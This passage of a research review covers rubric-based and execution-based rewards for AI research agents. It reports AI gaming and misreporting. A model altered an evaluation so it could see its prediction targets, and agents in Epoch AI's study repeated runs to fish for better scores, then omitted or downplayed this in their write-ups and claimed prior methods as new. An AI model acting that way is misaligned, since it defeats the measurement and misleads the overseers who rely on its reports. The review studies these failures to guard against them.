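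Rubrics often contain redundant criteria, which makes randomly dropping criteria less effective. If two criteria ask for the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only 25% of the time. The team therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and dropped each group as a whole. This added 0.8 to 2.8 points to the late scores, but the 2.8-point gain came from one of two pairs of runs in the medical setting, and in the other pair grouping did 1.1 points worse.

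### Attacking the rubric before training

Dropout can't help with a requirement that the rubric never mentions. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for such gaps before training starts. Their system, RubricArmor, repeats these steps for up to seven rounds:

1. An attacker writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect.
2. A separate judge confirms that the defect is real and makes the answer much worse.
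3. A repair agent revises the rubric so that the bad answer no longer gets full marks.
4. A reviewer checks that the new criteria catch the defect and that the valid old ones survive.

In the team's example, the rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer names Paris. An answer that places Paris in Asia gets full marks, so the revised rubric also checks the location. Similarly, an attacker writing a research plan might propose all the experiments the rubric requires but test the model on its own training data.

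On pairs of answers where one was known to be better, a judge using RubricArmor's rubrics picked the better answer 77.09% of the time, compared with 73.97% for the best rival method and 70.11% for rubrics that a model wrote in a single attempt. The revised rubrics were hardly longer. Writing out the bad answers mattered, since a version that only described possible defects reached 71.69%.

The team then trained three small models on 2,000 ordinary user requests with each kind of rubric. RubricArmor's rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, although many of the margins were small. On one benchmark that corrects for answer length, the 7-billion-parameter model had a win rate of 33.6%, compared with 32.4% for the best rival and 28.9% before training. The gains held up when benchmarks corrected for length and style. The team rightly calls this indirect evidence of less reward hacking,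 because they didn't measure wrongly awarded credit during training as Mahmoud and colleagues did.

Using RubricArmor for research would be harder, because its second step needs a judge that can tell when a polished answer is bad. A model can plausibly do this for a false statement about Paris, but TASTE and SoundnessBench found that models often can't do it for research proposals. The method would probably work best on concrete defects, such as leaked test data or a missing control group, and would do little for a plan that is sound but pointless.

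### Revising the rubric during training

A rubric written before training also becomes less suitable as the policy changes. *EvoRubrics* (2026) describes how fixed criteria can be too strict at first, so that every answer gets a similarly low score and the policy has little to learn from. Later, the policy can learn superficial ways to meet them. The paper proposes training a second model to write new criteria at every step that target the policy's remaining weaknesses. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) also updates the policy and rubric together, and its criteria became more concrete during training. Both papers report better results than with fixed rubrics. But scores from different steps are hard to compare when the rubric keeps changing, so these methods need a fixed outside test even more than ordinary training does.

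A more targeted option is to add a rule whenever a new exploit appears. Chen and colleagues describe how DR Tulu, a model that writes long research reports, was trained with negative rules that penalise exploits found during training. Such rules address the shortage of penalties that Mahmoud and colleagues found, but only after the policy has begun to exploit the gap and the exploit has been detected. Wang and colleagues suggest using their log-reading agent's findings to improve the reward, which could supply such rules automatically.

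Adding penalties may not be enough if a policy can make up for them elsewhere. In a weighted sum, a policy can recover the marks lost to a fatal flaw in a research plan by adding a timetable and a few more measurements. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) starts from the reversal that Mahmoud and colleagues found and changes how the verdicts are combined instead of rewriting the criteria. Another approach pairs the rubric with a test that runs the work. Chen and colleagues cite StitchCUDA, which trains models to write code for graphics processors and gives no net reward to code that satisfies the rubric but doesn't work.

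## Research ideas scored by running the experiment

Nobody carried out the plans from models trained on paper rubrics or the ideas from models trained on predicted citations, so every score was a prediction of how the work would turn out. Researchers can check such predictions by running the experiments, and can also use the measured results as the reward.

### Ratings before and after the work

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) compared experts' ratings of research ideas with ratings of the finished projects. The ideas came from the team's earlier study and proposed new ways of prompting language models. Human experts wrote some of them, and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the others. Forty-three researchers each chose their preferred topics and received one idea at random, without knowing its source. They spent an average of 103 hours on it and submitted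 code and a short paper. Another 58 experts, who also didn't know the ideas' sources, then wrote 181 reviews.

The table shows average ratings out of 10 for the 19 human ideas and 24 AI ideas.

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
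| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas were rated higher than the human ideas on all four measures before the experiments were run, but lower on all four afterwards. Their ratings fell significantly more than those of the human ideas, but with only 43 projects, the final differences could be due to chance. Poor implementation is unlikely to explain the fall, because the researchers could change experimental details but not the method, and reviewers gave the code for both kinds of idea the same average mark.

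A uniform fall in ratings wouldn't matter under GRPO, but the early ratings also barely predicted the later ones, which is more worrying. Overall ratings from before and after running the experiments correlated at −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ideas. Combining the two gives about 0.02, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.3 to 0.3.

Noisy reviewing explains some of this. If these reviewers agreed with each other as little as those at ICLR 2026 did, the scores from two small panels would correlate at only about 0.4 even when both rated the same finished papers. The experts may therefore have had a modest ability to predict which ideas would succeed, but the data contain no evidence of it.

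The written reviews suggest why prediction was hard. Reviewers of the untested ideas often assumed the method would work, and said their rating depended on it. One AI idea impressed a reviewer because it included a study with native speakers of several languages. The researcher who ran it replaced the speakers with a language-model judge to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the paper for having no human evaluation. Researchers replaced planned human studies in this way for six AI ideas, although excluding those ideas didn't change the conclusions. Another AI idea called for tests on a dataset that doesn't exist.

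All the ideas were about prompting, and the model that wrote the AI ideas is now old. Newer models may write ideas that hold up better when tested. But the raters were experts, and a judge trained to imitate the ratings they gave before the experiments were run would have the same difficulty telling which ideas will work. Si and colleagues suggest training a judge on the outcomes of past experiments instead.

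### The measured result as the reward

In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) replaced the human researchers with an automated system. For each idea, a language model writes ten candidate changes to an existing program and can try up to twice to repair each one that doesn't fit. The system applies the first change that fits, runs the program on GPUs, and returns the score. Qwen3-30B proposes the ideas and learns from the scores through GRPO.

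The team gave this policy two tasks. The pre-training task is to train a small language model on web text in 25 minutes. The score depends on validation loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text held back from training. The post-training task is to teach a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems. The starting program for this task is itself a version of GRPO, which the policy's ideas are meant to improve.

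| | Pre-training | Post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 / validation loss | best accuracy on validation problems |
| Reward if the code fails | 0 | 0 |
| Score of the unchanged program | 0.307 | 0.480 |
| Ideas per group | 128 | 256 |
| Average reward at the start | 0.194 | 0.253 |
| Average reward at the end | 0.246 | 0.343 |

The average reward rose in both settings, but the best reward in each group fluctuated without a clear upward trend. Si and colleagues argue that the best result matters more, since one breakthrough is worth more to science than many safe ideas. The averages were still below the score of the unchanged program, partly because failed ideas received zero reward.

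The policy had converged on simple ideas. In pre-training, 51 of the first 128 ideas proposed either swapping one standard method of rescaling the network's internal values for another or averaging saved versions of the model. By the end, 119 of 128 proposed one of these two changes.

### Why the policy preferred safe ideas

The pre-training reward gives a policy much more reason to avoid failure than to find an excellent idea. The reward is 1/loss, so the unchanged program, with a loss of 3.255, earns 0.307. The best idea in the study, found by a separate search, lowered the loss to 3.141 and would earn 0.318. An idea whose code crashes earns 0.

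Suppose a group has four ideas, one as good as that best idea, two that match the unchanged program and one that crashes.

| | Best idea | Matches the program | Matches the program | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.318 | 0.307 | 0.307 | 0 |
| Advantage | +0.63 | +0.55 | +0.55 | −1.73 |

Training would reinforce a change that achieves nothing almost as strongly as the best idea in the study. The rise in average reward could have come entirely from fewer failures. The average would have risen just as much if every working idea had only matched the unchanged program and the share of working ideas had grown from 63% to 80%.

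This can't be the whole explanation, because scores in the post-training setting differ much more between ordinary and excellent ideas, and the best result didn't improve there either. In both settings, the ideas that followed the longest reasoning failed more often than those that followed the shortest. Si and colleagues suggest that long reasoning tends to produce complicated ideas, which are harder to implement. The policy's reasoning became shorter during training. The policy also saw only one prompt in each setting, so it could earn a steady reward by repeating one answer.

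The team tried showing the policy its earlier ideas, and also tried rewarding longer reasoning and penalising similar ideas. None clearly helped in the first rounds, so they stopped those runs early. Giving failed ideas the unchanged program's score would stop penalising the policy for trying ambitious ideas, but the policy could then fill its groups with ideas that never run.

Better coding agents should reduce the problem, since some promising ideas failed only because the system couldn't implement them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Their success rate at launching training runs was still only 35%.

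Measured rewards can also be hacked. Several times during early development, models changed the small language model so that it had access to the words it was supposed to predict. The team then fixed the evaluation settings and made the model predict one word fragment at a time. This kind of fault is easier to repair than a judge's bias toward ambitious claims, because a program can rule it out once somebody notices it.

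### Evolutionary search

The team also tried evolutionary search, which uses the same scores without changing any model's weights. In each round, a language model generates some new ideas by combining the strengths of earlier ideas that beat the unchanged program. It generates others by reading a random sample of past ideas and proposing something different. The first rounds split the new ideas equally between these two methods, and later rounds rely more on combining ideas that worked.

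| | Unchanged program | Best found by search | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training, accuracy | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Pre-training, time to reach a set loss | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

Search found these results within ten rounds. The pre-training record is much harder to beat than the human result for post-training, perhaps because it came from a public competition, while the post-training result came from students on a Stanford course. With GPT-5, search also found better pre-training ideas than sampling the same number of ideas without feedback, so the model was making use of earlier results.

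These results don't show that search is a better method than reinforcement learning, because search used much stronger models (Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) than the policy that GRPO trained. Of the three, only Opus 4.5 kept finding better ideas as the rounds went on. The 69.4% result came from Sonnet 4.5 in the second round, after it found that a simpler training rule worked better and carefully tuned the rule's settings.

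Ideas can also narrow when the model's weights are not updated. *Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied systems that repeatedly edit a training program and keep each edit that improves a measured score. Over 500 rounds on four tasks, the number of distinct kinds of edit fell by 50% to 70%, but the edits continued to change different lines of code, so comparing only the code would not have revealed the narrowing.

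By round 300, gains on the measured score were 2.0 to 2.6 times as large as gains on separate tests. Some of that gap is natural, because the separate tests covered related but different skills. For example, one system improved its score on school mathematics problems, and a real improvement there might not help much with the science questions in the separate tests.

He et al. reduced both problems by favouring neglected kinds of edit, rejecting near-repeats and undoing recent changes when gains on a separate test fell too far behind. This cut the loss of variety by 69.1% and raised the share of the measured gain that carried over to tests the system had never used by 83.7% in relative terms, with little or no loss of speed.

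### Rubrics that check code and results

An execution reward needs a single number that defines success, and most research questions don't have one. In OpenAI's PaperBench, released in 2025, an agent has to replicate a machine-learning paper from scratch. The benchmark combines measurement with a rubric. According to *Into the Unknown* (2026), the replicated paper's authors helped write the rubric.

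Each PaperBench rubric is a tree that divides the replication of a paper into smaller and smaller parts, until each criterion is small enough to mark as met or not met. PaperBench has 8,316 such criteria for 20 papers. Each criterion covers whether the code implements a method correctly, whether the experiment ran, or whether the results match the paper's. The score of each branch is the weighted average of the scores directly below it.

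This invented example scores an attempt to replicate a paper which found that one training method is faster than another.

| Branch | Weight | Criteria | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both methods | 1 | first method coded (met), second method coded (met) | 1.00 |
| Main comparison | 2 | comparison coded (met), comparison ran (met), first method was faster (not met) | 0.67 |
| Whole replication | | | 0.78 |

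The attempt earns 78% without reproducing the paper's main finding. A policy could earn most of the marks from routine work, so the rubric's weights matter a lot.

A language model marked the criteria after the code had run on a fresh machine. The best judge had an F1 score of 0.83 against human marks. That is about as good as the stronger training judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' study, where 15% to 28% of newly earned credit was still wrong. PaperBench's judge has an easier task in one respect, because it can see the experiment's output instead of relying on the agent's account. The best agent in the original tests scored 21%.

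PaperBench can't score new research because its criteria come from completed studies. *Into the Unknown* keeps some of this structure but gives agents open scientific problems. A researcher who wrote an earlier paper supplies the direction, so a poor result can't be blamed on the agent's choice of question. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) reports results for 135 papers by nine agents. Reviewers found integrity defects in 114 papers, and none of the 135 met all the criteria that scientists had set. Only three agents produced any paper that passed the integrity review.

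### An attempt to rediscover a training method

Two other studies from 2026 closely examined finished AI research. In the first, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked agents to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had not seen the published method. Each got 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

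On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the published method's gain, but it also made training much slower. After adjusting for the slowdown and excluding gains from outside the task's scope, Epoch AI put the figure at 15%. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

Both write-ups made the results look better than they were. The agents had repeated almost identical training runs, which gave random variation more chances to produce a higher score. Even with a useless method, the best of ten runs scores, on average, about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's true performance. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that the repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out. Both agents also presented methods based on earlier work as new.

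A reward based on the best measured score would have encouraged the policy to raise its score by repeating its own runs. It would have been safer to have a separate program rerun the final method several times and to reward the average. That takes more compute, but it prevents the policy from raising its score this way.

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had probably seen the published paper in training, and Fable 5 received its full text in a separate test, but none of the three matched the original result. A low measured score can therefore reflect poor execution of a good idea, and a policy trained on such scores would learn to avoid that idea.

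Owen and Bye's summary doesn't include an AI reviewer's verdict on the write-ups. Getting one would be useful, because the write-ups left out the information a reviewer would need to mark them down.

### AI studies graded by the original authors

The second study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. One was how to control a language model's persona, and the other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 to spend on model use and additional credit for GPUs. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

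They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had handled all the engineering and proposed hypotheses much like the authors' own first ideas. But they tested their most ambitious hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, abandoned those hypotheses within about ten hours and wrote papers about negative results. One author called the step from a few failed tests to a general conclusion "a huge leap". In the persona study, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five.

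The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approach to the question. Two papers are a very small sample, although another run with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar failures. But the problems were concrete, and the agents' own reviews had identified many of them.

Unlike Epoch AI, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. Their agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. One possible reason is that these agents had no single number to raise, while Epoch AI's agents had a score to beat, but the tasks differed in too many other ways to be sure.

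### AI reviews of the rejected papers

The agents also sent their drafts to AI reviewers, so this is the closest available test of whether such a reviewer recognises failed research. One reviewer was a separate copy of the agent that saw only the finished paper and a conference review form. It never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents gave that verdict too much weight and mentioned it in their final reports.

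The final AI reviews made many of the same criticisms as the human experts. Both objected that the agent behind the persona paper had picked convenient personality traits to study, and that the handful of failed measures in the other paper couldn't show that no measure would work. But the AI reviews listed these serious faults alongside many minor ones. The agents gave them all about equal weight and responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, without changing the research.

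A policy trained on such reviews might learn the same response if caveats raised the score. Here, caveats never changed the self-review to an acceptance, which is encouraging.

However, both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge. A simple next test would be to send the original authors' papers to the same AI reviewers and see whether the reviewers score good work on the same question any higher.
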